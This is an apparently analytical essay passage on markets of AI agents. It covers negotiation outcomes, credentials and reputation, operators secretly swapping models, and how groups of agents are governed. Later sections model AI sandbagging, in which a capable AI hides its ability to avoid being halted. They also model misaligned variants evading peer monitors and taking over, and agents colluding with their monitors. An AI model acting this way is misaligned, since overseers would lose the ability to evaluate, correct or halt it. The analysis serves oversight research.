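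Instructions can matter a lot when they change what an agent is trying to achieve. In most of Liang and Xu's negotiations, a deal lost value with each round of delay, and the prompts told both agents how patient each side was. Among the factors the experiment varied, stated patience accounted for 90% of the variation in how the agents divided the gains. A firm's prompt can state more or less patience than the firm really has. These results don't conflict with Anthropic's, which compared friendly and tough bargaining styles. In practice, though, a firm may struggle to convince the other side's agent that it is patient, whereas the agents in the experiment were told.

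### When the more capable agent gains less

Anthropic compared only its own models. More capable models also did better in other experiments within a single model family. Zhu and colleagues tested six Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the larger ones got better prices as both buyers and sellers. In Liang and Xu's experiment, against a seller using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a buyer using the same model received 37.9% of the gains from the deal, while a buyer using the weaker GPT-5-mini received 35.2%.

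Liang and Xu found that, across model families, the provider was a better predictor of who gained than the capability tier. When they had each model negotiate against itself, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. Both sides were equally capable, so a capability gap can't explain these differences. The models seem to have different habits as buyers and sellers, which in Sharp and colleagues' terms are more a matter of disposition than capability.

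These tendencies persist against other opponents. Alibaba's top model was among the most capable in the experiment, yet it kept only 27% of the gains when selling to the other two providers' top models, the lowest share of any. Google's top model received 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. When two providers' top models bargained, swapping the buyer and seller roles shifted the division of gains by 7 to 18 percentage points. Swapping the roles between tiers of the same family shifted it by about 17 points.

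Some of these tendencies depend on language. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share for GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while results for Google's two higher-tier models shifted in the seller's favour. Anyone choosing an agent would therefore want at least separate scores for buying and selling.

Capability better predicted how much the two sides gained together. Setting aside the cost of delay, the top tier achieved 98.9% of the largest possible joint gain and the lowest tier 91.0%, even though the stronger models took more rounds to agree (3.25 against 2.75). All the models were slower than the theoretical benchmark, which predicts agreement after 1.25 rounds on average. When delay was costly, this slowness used up 21 to 34% of the possible gain. In these contracts, unlike the price haggling in Project Deal, both sides can benefit from better agents because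 the quantity chosen affects the total profit.

### Unequal outcomes without adverse selection

None of these experiments shows adverse selection, because none shows better agents leaving a market. The market in which agents trade goods for their users is also distinct from the one in which users hire agents.

In the market for goods, a capable agent benefits its user whether or not anyone else recognises its ability. In Project Deal, sellers represented by Opus got higher prices even though buyers' agents weren't told which model they faced. Users with weak agents have the most reason to leave such a market, whereas in the lemons model it is the sellers of good products who leave. Adverse selection could still arise in the market for hiring agents if users can't tell which agent serves them better.

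The experiments contain no such hiring market. In Project Deal, Anthropic assigned the agents and charged nothing for them. Afterwards, 46% of participants said they would pay for a similar service, but nobody had to choose between a cheap agent and an expensive one. In Project Swap, the researchers chose the models for each re-run. Zhu and colleagues matched every model with every other. An agent could reject a deal, but its model returned for the next negotiation however little it had earned. Liang and Xu also fixed the pairings. The type hidden from their sellers was the buyer's demand for the product, not the capability of the buyer's agent.

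Trade in goods doesn't seem to have shrunk in Project Deal's mixed markets either. The four markets produced 782 deals, including 186 in the real market, which was all-Opus. Unless the other all-Opus market had more than 205, the two mixed markets together had at least as many deals as the two all-Opus ones. The comparison is rough because giving some users Haiku lowered the average capability as well as widening the spread.

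If users can't judge an agent even after using it, one condition for adverse selection is met. Good agents may still stay in the market, though, as they would in Mittal's registries if callers never discovered the errors. Suppose people pay $10 for an agent, whichever model it uses, and a strong model costs its operator $6 to run while a weak one costs $2. The strong agent's operator makes a $4 profit and has no reason to leave. But it could double that profit by quietly switching to the weak model, and few users would complain if they notice as little as those in Project Deal seem to have done.

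## Can tests, credentials and reputation tell strong agents from weak ones?

An operator that quietly switches to a weaker model keeps the extra profit only while buyers can't tell. Economists have studied three ways for buyers to find out. In signalling, the seller takes a step that would be too expensive for a seller of poor goods, such as offering a long guarantee. In screening, the buyer sets a test on which good and bad sellers get different results. Reputation lets later buyers see how earlier deals turned out. When one of these works, the market moves from pooling, where strong and weak agents look alike, to separating, where buyers can tell them apart.

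Mittal proposes a "trust layer" that would add tests, credentials and reputation to agent registries. It would consist of optional fields and records on top of MCP and A2A, so it wouldn't require retraining models or replacing the existing standards.

To signal quality, each listing would describe how well the agent performs. In Mittal's example, the listing for an agent that summarises contract clauses has a stated reliability of about 0.91, with the name, size and date of the benchmark behind that figure. It also includes the model version and a warning that accuracy falls on texts longer than about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and it expires after thirty days. Because an operator can enter any number, the signal is reliable only to the extent that others can reproduce the evidence for it.

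A caller can screen an agent by giving it a task whose answer the caller already knows before handing over the real job. Or an independent attester can test the agent once and sign a statement of the result for many callers to use. In a reputation system, callers record the outcome of each job, and an agent's reputation improves when agents with good records vouch for it.

### When honest advertising pays

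Let $B_H$ be what a provider earns when callers believe its agent is strong, and $B_L$ what it earns when they believe the agent is weak. The gain from overclaiming is $g = B_H - B_L$. A credential costs $c_H$ for the provider of a strong agent and $c_H + c$ for the provider of a weak one, because faking competence is harder than demonstrating it.

The provider of a weak agent earns $B_L$ by advertising honestly. If it obtains the credential anyway, it earns $B_H - c_H - c$. Honesty therefore pays better if

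$$c_H + c > g.$$

The credential must also be worth having for the provider of a strong agent, which requires $c_H \le g$. If strong agents can earn the credential for free, the only remaining condition is $c > g$, meaning that providers advertise honestly when the cost of sustaining an overclaim exceeds the gain from it.

Mittal added the trust layer to his simulation, where the gain from overclaiming is 0.37 (reliability of 0.92 minus 0.55). As he raised the cost of overclaiming past 0.37, the share of providers that overclaimed fell from more than half to almost none, and the reliability that callers obtained rose from about 0.65 to 0.92. With the cost at one and a half times the gain, 58% of providers paid to become reliable, while the others found it too expensive. The layer therefore helped callers avoid unreliable providers, but some providers remained unreliable. These results follow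 from Mittal's assumptions and aren't evidence about real registries.

Wider dispersion raises $g$, because buyers pay a larger premium for a strong agent when the alternative is worse. This alone would increase the incentive to overclaim, but dispersion also affects $c$, because a much weaker agent has more trouble passing a test.

### A test with twenty tasks

Suppose a caller gives an agent 20 tasks with known answers and hires it only if it gets at least 17 right. If the agent has reliability $r$ and its errors are independent, it passes with probability

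$$P(r) = \sum_{k=17}^{20} \binom{20}{k} r^k (1-r)^{20-k}.$$

An agent with a reliability of 0.90 passes the test 86.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% for an agent at 0.85 and 10.7% for one at 0.70. The table compares two markets in which half the agents have a reliability of 0.90 and the other half are weaker.

| Weaker agents' reliability | Chance that a weaker agent passes | Strong agents among those that pass | Average reliability without a test | Average reliability of agents that pass |
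|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 10.7% | 89% | 80.0% | 87.8% |
| 0.85 | 64.8% | 57% | 87.5% | 87.9% |

Hiring a weaker agent by mistake lowers reliability by 20 percentage points in the first market (from 0.90 to 0.70) and by 5 in the second (from 0.90 to 0.85). Wider dispersion makes a wrong choice more harmful, but it also makes the two types easier to tell apart. The test would need some 240 tasks, about twelve times as many as it has, to separate the types in the second market as sharply as it does in the first. After the existing test, callers in both markets get almost the same reliability.

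The two markets also differ in their mean, but dispersion affects how much the test helps even when the mean stays at 80%. If the two types of agent are 82.5% and 77.5% reliable, they pass 53% and 31% of the time, and hiring only agents that pass raises average reliability by 0.6 percentage points. If they are 90% and 70% reliable, the gain is 7.8 points.

### Retries and fresh identities

A test doesn't make overclaiming expensive if weak agents can keep retaking it. Running 20 tasks may cost an operator very little. An agent with a reliability of 0.70 passes about one attempt in nine, so if its operator can return under a new name after every failure, it has a 68% chance of passing within ten attempts.

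Charging for each attempt solves this problem, within limits. Suppose a credential is worth $1 to the provider for every percentage point of reliability that separates strong agents from weak ones. In the market with reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.70, it is worth $20. An attempt has an expected value of $2.14 for a weak agent and $17.34 for a strong one, so any fee between these amounts deters only weak agents. In the market with reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.85, the fee has to be between $3.24 and $4.34, and a registry that knew agents' abilities only roughly could easily miss that range. Wider dispersion raises the gain from overclaiming in this example, but it also makes the range of workable fees much wider.

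Reputation is also less reliable when an operator with a bad record can start again under a new identity. Mittal assumes that identities last long enough to build up a history, and he concedes that the problem may have no solution at the protocol level if they don't. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) explains why lasting identities are hard to establish for AI systems, which can copy themselves, split, merge and disappear. It distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which picks out a persistent agent with stable goals. Thin identity might be enough for a registry, because test results and complaints could stay attached to the owner even if the agent were renamed.

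### Attesters and silent model swaps

Attesters save callers from testing every agent themselves, but a provider could pay an attester for a good result. Mittal proposes that attesters publish a signed record of each test, including the random seed, so that anyone can rerun it. Attesters could also post a bond and forfeit it to callers if an audit shows that they inflated a score. Callers would compare each attester's predictions with their own results, and callers that trusted no attester could still test agents themselves.

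Mittal concedes that a corrupt attester can profit until callers have seen enough bad results. A public record exposes invented scores but not a biased choice of tasks. If the test itself is public, an operator can train a weak agent on the answers. The agent would then pass as easily as a strong one, and $c$ would fall to almost zero. Keeping the tasks secret avoids this, but then outsiders can't repeat the test.

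Even a credential that was accurate when issued becomes misleading if the operator later switches to a different model. Mittal's trust layer discards old evidence when the model version changes, but an operator that wants to hide the swap won't update the version number. Callers have to retest the agent to detect the change. The 20-task test would detect a drop from 0.90 to 0.70 in 89% of cases, but would miss a drop to 0.85 about 65% of the time. It would also wrongly fail an unchanged agent 13% of the time. The test tasks have to look like ordinary jobs, because otherwise the operator can send them to the strong model and everything else to the weak one. Mittal gives no figures on how often operators swap models.

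Reputation can deter a swap if the operator has enough future business to lose. In the earlier example, the strong model costs the operator $6 per job and the weak one $2. Suppose callers pay $10 for an agent they know to be strong and $4 for one they know to be weak, so the operator earns $4 per job with the strong model and $2 with the weak one. Secretly using the weak model for one job saves $4. If callers find out, the operator loses $2 on every later job. If the operator values each job at 99% of the one before, the losses are worth $198 today, and a detection chance of just over 2% makes the swap unprofitable. If it values each job at only 90% of the one before, the losses are worth $18, and the chance has to exceed 22%.

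Mittal argues more generally that reputation adds to the cost of overclaiming, since a provider caught doing it loses the premium on future jobs. But that loss doesn't deter a provider whose agent is weak and can't improve. Such a provider earns $B_H$ until callers find out and then $B_L$, which it would have earned all along by being honest. Deterring it requires a penalty, such as exclusion from the registry or the loss of a deposit, that leaves it worse off than an honest provider with a weak agent. Mittal includes deposits only as an option.

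### A simulated labour market

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a gig economy called AI-Work. Each agent has a hidden skill level for every type of task and a public reputation based on its past results. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains one skill. Nobody observes the skill levels directly, including the agents, which have to infer how competitive they are from their results. This differs from the lemons model, where sellers know the quality of what they sell.

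The platform ranks bids using reputation $q$ and the bid as a share of the client's budget, $x$. In the baseline, the score is proportional to

$$q^{0.6}\, x^{-0.4}.$$

An agent with a reputation of 0.5 can match a rival with 0.8 by bidding about half as much. The platform adds random variation before it allocates the jobs. It then updates the winners' reputations, giving recent results more weight. A newcomer starts from a community average, so in a real registry an agent with a poor record could improve its rating by registering again. This can't happen in the simulation because its set of agents is fixed.

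Chiu and colleagues ran eight language models against two simple fixed strategies for 100 rounds. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B won the largest market share, 15.0%, followed by GPT-5 with 14.2%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came last with 3.7%. GPT-OSS-120B won mostly by bidding low. Its winning bids averaged 55% of the budget, compared with 74% for GPT-5.

A large market share in AI-Work is not a reliable sign of good work. Across the ten competitors, the correlation between reputation and market share is only about 0.2. One of the fixed strategies had an average reputation of 3.33 out of 5, nearly the same as GPT-OSS-120B's 3.34, but won just 5.2% of the market. GPT-5's reputation was only 2.80. In another experiment, where every language-model agent ran on GPT-5, prompting some of them to reason about their own ability, their rivals and their long-term plans raised their market share to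 14.3%, compared with 9.7% and 9.3% for the two groups given standard prompts. One of those two groups had a higher average reputation than the agents prompted to reason this way.

Agents' wages, set by their winning bids, fell when the platform revealed earlier winning prices. Across the variants Chiu and colleagues tried, late bids averaged 61% of the client's budget with open prices and 71% with sealed ones. Agents generally trained less when prices were open. This resembles the decline in Mittal's simulation, where providers stop paying for reliability, but here price competition weakens the incentive to improve. Paying agents according to the quality of their work raised the platform's measure of client benefit from 0.31 to 0.66 but affected training less consistently.

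Letting agents do several jobs at once concentrated work among those with the best reputations. In runs with agents that acted at random, the Gini coefficient (0 when all agents get equal shares, approaching 1 when one gets everything) was 0.70 with one type of job. It was 0.24 with 64 types, because agents could build reputations in different niches.

AI-Work doesn't show whether dispersion causes adverse selection, because agents could not leave the market and Chiu and colleagues did not vary the spread of skill while holding its average fixed. In the main experiments, a formula also calculated the quality of each agent's work from its simulated skill, so the language models competed on how well they bid and planned rather than on how well they could do the work. Chiu and colleagues suspect that perfect, free verification would make reputation redundant and leave agents to compete on price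 alone, but they haven't tested this.

### How insurers sort good risks from bad

Insurers face the same problem with their customers, who may know more about their own agents than the insurer does. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, consider the risk of adverse selection high by default. Careful firms may find a premium based on average risk too expensive and decline cover. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risk and could gain from demand for such cover, though the contributors also include academics and staff of large insurers.

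Insurers need to know an agent's risk, which can vary widely among equally capable systems. Trout and colleagues compare two agents that give customers financial advice by voice. The agents may look alike, but only one has output filters and proper human oversight. They also cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several companies' models. The results varied dramatically even though the models were similar in age and capability. These examples show that insurers face hidden differences in risk, but they aren't evidence that careful firms are already declining to buy cover.

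Adverse selection is probably limited for now. Trout and colleagues report that as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk was in policies that neither mentioned nor priced it. Firms don't buy general cyber insurance mainly because of their agents. Selection should matter more once insurers sell separate cover for AI. Even then, firms have to know their own risk to act on it, and only one in five businesses in a Deloitte survey reported mature governance of autonomous agents. An insurer that tests agents thoroughly might know more about them than its customers do.

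Trout and colleagues want insurers to rely less on annual questionnaires and more on repeated tests. Some tests would measure how often an agent fails under normal conditions. In others, called red teaming, experts would attack the system to see how much damage it could do. Premiums would depend on the results, the safeguards and how much the firm uses its agents. The tests have to be frequent because models and their weaknesses change from month to month, and some standards already require them every quarter. They also propose lower premiums for firms that give testers deeper access. This discount would itself help screen firms, since those with good safeguards have less to lose from a close inspection.

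### Strong agents that appear weak

In all of these markets, providers want their agents to look capable. Where a high score brings restrictions, they have an incentive to make their agents look weak, which is much easier than making weak agents look strong. If a test requires 17 correct answers out of 20, a strong agent can fail by deliberately giving four wrong ones, but an agent with a reliability of 0.70 can't choose to pass. Experimenters have induced language models to underperform deliberately on capability tests.

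*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), a paper on whether humans and AI will continue to benefit each other, models capability evaluation as a game. An AI is either highly capable or not, and whether it is aligned is independent of its capability. A highly capable AI can show its ability or hide it, and hiding it reduces the AI's payoff by $\zeta$. An evaluation detects the concealment with probability $\eta$. Humans then see either high or low capability and decide whether to halt the AI or let it continue. The AI receives $V$ if it continues and nothing if it is halted.

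Mohseni assumes that humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, because the possible harm from a misaligned one outweighs the benefit of an aligned one. An AI that shows its ability therefore gets nothing. One that hides it continues with probability $1-\eta$, so all highly capable AIs hide if

$$\zeta < (1-\eta)V.$$

Suppose continuing is worth 10 to an agent and hiding reduces its payoff by 3. If the detection probability is 0.60, hiding has an expected benefit of 0.40 × 10 = 4, which exceeds the reduction. At 0.75, the expected benefit is only 2.5, so hiding leaves the agent worse off. The break-even probability is 0.70.

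The result also requires that highly capable AIs not be too common, because otherwise humans would distrust a low score too. Suppose humans gain 1 from letting a weak AI continue and lose 2 on average from letting a highly capable one continue. With a detection probability of 0.60, trusting a low score is worthwhile as long as no more than 56% of AIs are highly capable. Above that share, the game has no equilibrium in which every player sticks to one choice.

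In this equilibrium, hiding is not evidence of misalignment, because aligned and misaligned AIs both do it. Suppose 20 of 100 highly capable AIs are misaligned and all 100 hide. An evaluation that detects hiding with probability 0.60 catches, on average, 12 misaligned and 48 aligned AIs. Misaligned AIs make up 20% of those caught, the same as their share of all 100.

This conclusion depends on what "aligned" means. Mohseni's aligned AI values human welfare but has no particular aversion to deception. If such an aversion raised its cost of hiding from 3 to 6, it would show its ability at a detection probability of 0.60. Only misaligned AIs would then hide, so concealment would be strong evidence of misalignment. Concealment could also be evidence of alignment. At a detection probability of 0.75, an aligned AI that valued continuing at 14, because it counted the benefit to humans, would still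 hide (0.25 × 14 = 3.5, which exceeds the cost of 3), while a misaligned one would not.

Mohseni recommends against basing the decision to halt an AI on capability alone, because that gives every capable AI a reason to hide its ability. If humans halted only AIs that failed a separate alignment test, an aligned AI could safely show its full ability. But the test would have to be harder for a misaligned AI to pass than for an aligned one, and a very capable misaligned AI might know which answers the evaluators wanted.

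## Do unequal capabilities make a group of agents harder to govern?

Tests, credentials and reputation sort agents one at a time. Agents that work together also need rules, such as a ban on keeping a client's files after a job, and someone to enforce them. Other agents may have to do much of the checking, because people can't read everything agents send one another.

Governance breakdown is a lasting fall in rule-following or sanctioning that the group does not reverse without outside help. It can be measured by tracking the violation rate, the share of violations that lead to a sanction, and how quickly both return to normal after a shock. For example, suppose some operators switch to a new model and the violation rate jumps from 4% to 15%. The group has recovered if the rate is back near 4% a month later, but governance has broken down if the rate stays at 15% until someone outside the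 group steps in.

Someone other than the group's own monitors has to count the violations. If the true violation rate doubles from 10% to 20% while the share the monitors detect falls from 80% to 30%, the recorded rate falls from 8% to 6%, and the rules seem to be working better.

Unequal capability could cause governance to break down in two ways. Weaker agents may fail to detect when stronger ones break the rules, and rule-breakers may spread until too few honest monitors remain.

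### Escaping detection by peers

Suppose the chance that a peer detects a violation follows the Elo formula from the first section, so a peer catches an evenly matched agent half the time. Suppose also that an agent saves 20% of its resources by breaking the rule but loses half of them if caught. The agent then gains on average by breaking the rule if the chance of detection is below 40%, which happens when it is rated more than about 70 points above the peer monitoring it.

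In a group of five agents rated from 980 to 1,020 in steps of 10, a randomly chosen peer catches the strongest agent 46% of the time, so no agent gains by breaking the rule. If the ratings run from 800 to 1,200 in steps of 100, peers catch the strongest agent 21% of the time and the second strongest 35%, and both gain by breaking the rule. Both groups have an average rating of 1,000 and an average detection rate of 50%. Wider dispersion makes the strongest agents harder to catch and the weakest easier to catch, with peers catching the weakest agent in the second group 79% of the time.

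Matching monitors to agents helps. If the strongest agent checks the others, it catches the second strongest 64% of the time. Only the strongest agent is then not deterred, because its best available monitor catches it 36% of the time, slightly less than deterrence requires. The example shows how dispersion alone could weaken enforcement, but it assumes that detection follows an Elo curve, and real detection might depend much less on the capability gap.

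### Rule-breakers among the monitors

Mohseni analyses how rule-breakers spread in a population of different versions of AI systems, called variants. An aligned variant gives up a share $x$ of its resources to benefit humans and keeps $1-x$. A misaligned variant gives up nothing, but monitors detect it with probability $q$ and take away a fraction $s$ of what it has, so on average it keeps $1-sq$. The sanction can be any loss, including lost customers.

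Mohseni assumes that variants grow in proportion to what they keep. Misaligned variants therefore spread if $1-sq$ is greater than $1-x$, which means

$$sq < x.$$

If the monitors come from outside the population, $q$ doesn't depend on how many variants are misaligned. Misaligned variants then either die out or take over, whatever share they start with.

The result changes if the monitors come from the same population and misaligned variants don't report one another. When a share $z$ of the population is misaligned, the detection probability falls to $q(1-z)$. The two kinds of variant grow equally fast when $sq(1-z) = x$, which gives a tipping point at

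$$z^* = 1 - \frac{x}{sq}.$$

Misaligned variants die out below this share and take over above it. With $x = 0.2$ and $s = 0.5$, the tipping point falls quickly as detection gets worse.

| Detection probability when misaligned variants are rare | Expected sanction | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0 |

In the first row, a shock that raises the misaligned share from 10% to 45% fades by itself, while one that raises it to 55% is permanent. Recovery is slower near the tipping point. If each variant's growth in a round follows directly from what it keeps, a misaligned share of 10% falls to 8.2% after one round, but one of 45% falls only to 44.4%. A group that takes unusually long to recover from a small shock may therefore be close to breakdown. In the last row, even one misaligned variant is enough to start a takeover.

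Mohseni assumes, rather than proves, that the detection probability $q$ falls as AI becomes more capable. He suggests that his result on hidden capability supports this, but $q$ is fixed in that model. In his numerical example, $q$ is $0.9a/(1+\kappa/10)$, where $a$ is the monitors' share of the population and $\kappa$ is capability. When monitors make up 80% of the population, $q$ is 65% at a capability of 1, 36% at 10 and under 7% at 100. The monitors are as capable as the variants they check, so the formula implies that hiding gets easier even when both sides improve equally. If monitors got better at finding violations as fast as variants got better at hiding them, $q$ would not fall.

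With this formula, selection among variants can leave humans worse off than before AI after much less growth in capability. On Mohseni's path, this happens after about 180-fold growth if the mix of variants is fixed, and after about 110-fold, 30-fold and 7-fold growth with slow, medium and fast selection. AI's bargaining power and independence from humans also rise along the path, and Mohseni chose all the parameters for illustration.

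The variants in this model differ in alignment but not in capability, so the tipping point doesn't by itself show an effect of capability dispersion. A capability gap matters if it lowers $q$. In the Elo example, a misaligned variant with a 100-point lead over its monitors would face a detection probability of 36%, too low for any tipping point to exist. Taking monitors from outside the population they check, as Mohseni recommends, removes the tipping point but only helps if the outsiders are good enough at finding violations.

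### Competing for a shared resource

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied agents sharing a limited resource without monitors. The seven agents used small language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 to 410 million parameters. In each round, every agent either tried to use the resource or held back, like electric cars deciding whether to go to a charging station. The agents saw how many had tried in recent rounds but didn't know the capacity, which ranged from one to six places. If there was room for all the agents that tried, they each gained a point and the others each lost one. If there wasn't, those that tried lost a point and the others gained one.

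Johnson compared a simple baseline with populations that mixed models, learned from their results or formed groups. When the resource had places for fewer than about half the agents, the populations that mixed models and learned caused more overload than the baseline. When places were plentiful, they caused almost none. With a single place, the most elaborate population overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time, yet the agents that tended to follow their model's forecast won 84% of their rounds. Among fifteen agents, forming groups cut overload by 11.9 percentage points when there were places for 40% of them, but raised it by 8.9 points when there were places for 67%.

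The baseline makes this hard to interpret as evidence against diversity. Johnson describes it as a population of identical models, but he calculated its results instead of running the models. He assumed that each agent tries for a place with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. Seven such agents overload a single place only 26% of the time, but their rule uses the capacity, which the real agents didn't know.

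The experiment varied model family, learning, grouping and scarcity, but not the spread of capability around a fixed average. Johnson also cites a test by Mori and colleagues in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the small models in the same game, but that result concerns the level of capability rather than its spread. Overload is also a failure of coordination. The agents had no rule to break and no power to sanction one another, so the experiment couldn't produce a governance breakdown in the sense used here.

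### Agents that no one can inspect together

Enforcement gets harder when agents belong to different organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. One organisation may govern every agent, several may share an environment under agreed rules, or agents may meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. In the second and third settings, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can address.

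Suppose the planning agent from the first section hires a data-cleaning agent, which secretly passes the client's files to a third agent run by another company. The client's firm sees a clean dataset, and the third company sees an ordinary job. Someone could detect the violation only by comparing all three agents' records, and nobody has the authority to demand them. As a result, nobody knows the violation rate for the whole group or the share of violations that lead to a sanction.

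This problem would exist even if all the agents were equally capable. Dispersion adds to it because an organisation that runs every agent can decide how much their abilities differ and assign its strongest models as monitors, while nobody makes those decisions on the open internet. Reid and colleagues analyse where controls stop working in three settings, which differ in shared governance rather than in the agents' capability.

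### Why similar agents fail together

Identical agents have no capability gaps, but they tend to miss the same violations, which is why Mittal objects to relying on a vote. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that such a failure looks like corroboration, because every agent agrees and none reports a problem.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using more than 350 models. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, pairs agreed on 42% of such questions, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models, they agreed on 60%, compared with 33% by chance. One Google model and one from the company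 Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

More accurate models had more errors in common. On HELM, if two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement on errors was about 13 percentage points higher, while coming from the same company added only 2 points. On HuggingFace, the increases were 5 points for accuracy and 7 for a shared company. Some of the agreement between accurate models may not reflect real errors, because two strong models can both be marked wrong for a correct answer if the official answer is wrong.

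Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs. Twenty firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the applicants it ranked in the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Part of the difference is harmless, since good models should all reject applicants who don't fit the job.

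Forecasting gives a sense of how little extra copies can add. If $N$ forecasters are equally accurate and every pair's errors have correlation $\rho$, their average is as good as that of

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between agents that run the same model, so ten of them are worth about 1.4 independent ones. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a difference well within the margin of error.

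Errors can be just as correlated between models from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the same formula, consulting all three is equivalent to consulting about 1.2 independent forecasters. According to the paper, the correlation between human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

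### When a shared error moves a market

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, examined the consequences for trading by giving seven models 64 scenarios and separating each model's trades into a response to mispricing and a remainder. The remainders were more strongly correlated in pairs of more capable models. Averaging across more models could at most roughly halve the variance of a single model, from 0.021 to 0.010, because the shared part does not cancel out.

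Ross and colleagues conclude that using more providers doesn't address the main cause, since sharing a provider had no significant effect on the correlation. That is a strong conclusion to draw from seven models, because only three of the 21 pairs could have shared a provider. The pairs also overlap, which makes the apparent effect of capability less certain than the reported statistics suggest.

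They then simulated a market with language-model traders and traders that bought and sold at random. With accurate information, prices stayed closer to the asset's true value as more language models replaced random traders. In another version, every model received eight comments per round claiming the displayed fair value was 25 to 30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

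The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so some of the damage may have come from agents following instructions. Each simulated market used only one language model, so Ross and colleagues did not vary the spread of capability or the mix of models. The experiment shows that a uniform group can fail badly when its members all receive the same false information. A mixed group might have done no better, since its members would have read the same comments.

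*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) included the level and spread of capability as separate variables. Three agents each received part of the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question, then traded in a market whose price should have moved towards the right answer. Eight teams used three copies of one model, and four combined different models. Galanis measured each model's capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which the teams' averages ranged from 7 to 46. The main experiment comprised 1,772 markets.

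A higher average capability score reduced the mean error, mainly by preventing markets from ending up confidently wrong. A wider spread of scores had no detectable effect on the mean or median error, but it reduced the error at the 80th percentile, where the worst fifth of markets begins. Adding ten points to the standard deviation reduced that error about three quarters as much as adding ten points to the average.

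This is weak evidence that a mixed team is less likely to go badly wrong, because there were only four mixed teams and the significance test treated separate markets with the same team as independent. The models in each team also always traded in the same order. In the most unequal team, the strongest model went first, so the effect of spread is hard to separate from the effect of position.

Capability gaps had a clearer effect on who made money. Galanis's estimates imply that when one trader's score rises by a point, its profit rises by about £10 and each of its two rivals loses nearly £4. As in Project Deal, each user has a reason to upgrade their agent.

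More capable models did not improve accuracy in the hardest setting. In a later experiment with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16.7% of markets in that setting reached the right answer, compared with 18.7% for the earlier teams. The main change was that fewer markets were confidently wrong and more had prices near 50%.

### The price of variety

Evaluators that fail independently are valuable, but not at any level of accuracy. Suppose three evaluators vote on whether an agent broke a rule. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

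$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896.$$

Now replace two of them with different models that are right only 60% of the time. The majority is right if the strong evaluator is right and at least one of the others agrees, or if the strong one is wrong and both others are right:

$$0.8 \times (1 - 0.4^2) + 0.2 \times 0.6^2 = 0.744.$$

The strong evaluator would do better alone, since it is right 80% of the time. Including the two weaker evaluators is worthwhile only if each is right at least two thirds of the time.

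The table adds two panels of similar evaluators. In the panel with a correlation of 0.68, the three evaluators are assumed to be right or wrong together in 68% of cases and independent in the rest.

| Panel | Errors | Majority is right | Verdict is right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three at 80% | Independent | 89.6% | 98.5% |
| Three at 80% | Correlation of 0.68 | 83.1% | 83.6% |
| Three at 80% | Always together | 80.0% | 80.0% |
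| One at 80%, two at 70% | Independent | 82.6% | 95.6% |
| One at 80%, two at 60% | Independent | 74.4% | 90.0% |

Adding two independent models with 70% accuracy to a strong model is about as useful in a vote as adding two more copies of the strong model with correlated errors. But a unanimous result is more reliable when it comes from a mixed panel. Even the panel with two 60% evaluators is right 90% of the time when it is unanimous, compared with 84% for the panel of copies. It is unanimous in only a third of cases, so relying on unanimity means sending most cases to someone else for a decision. Gradient Institute suggests treating unanimity in ambiguous situations as a possible warning sign, which makes sense for panels whose members are much alike.

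As in the markets for agents, dispersion does more harm when nobody can see it. If someone knew that one evaluator was right 80% of the time and the other two 60%, the best rule would be to always follow the most accurate one. Accuracy would then be 80%, instead of 74.4% under majority voting.

### Collusion

The same reasoning applies when monitors and the agents they check might collude to hide violations. Suppose a scheme needs all three agents in a group, and each would take part 30% of the time. Three copies that always decide alike would collude 30% of the time, while three agents that decide independently would collude 2.7% of the time. If the agents' decisions were as strongly correlated as the forecasting errors of identical models, they would collude about 21% of the time. Including one different kind of agent could therefore be a useful safeguard, provided that it decides independently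 of the others.

A capability gap could undo this protection, because a strong agent might persuade a weaker one to take part, or hide the scheme from it. The best mix for preventing collusion would be different models of similar ability, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that highly capable models are the most likely to share blind spots.

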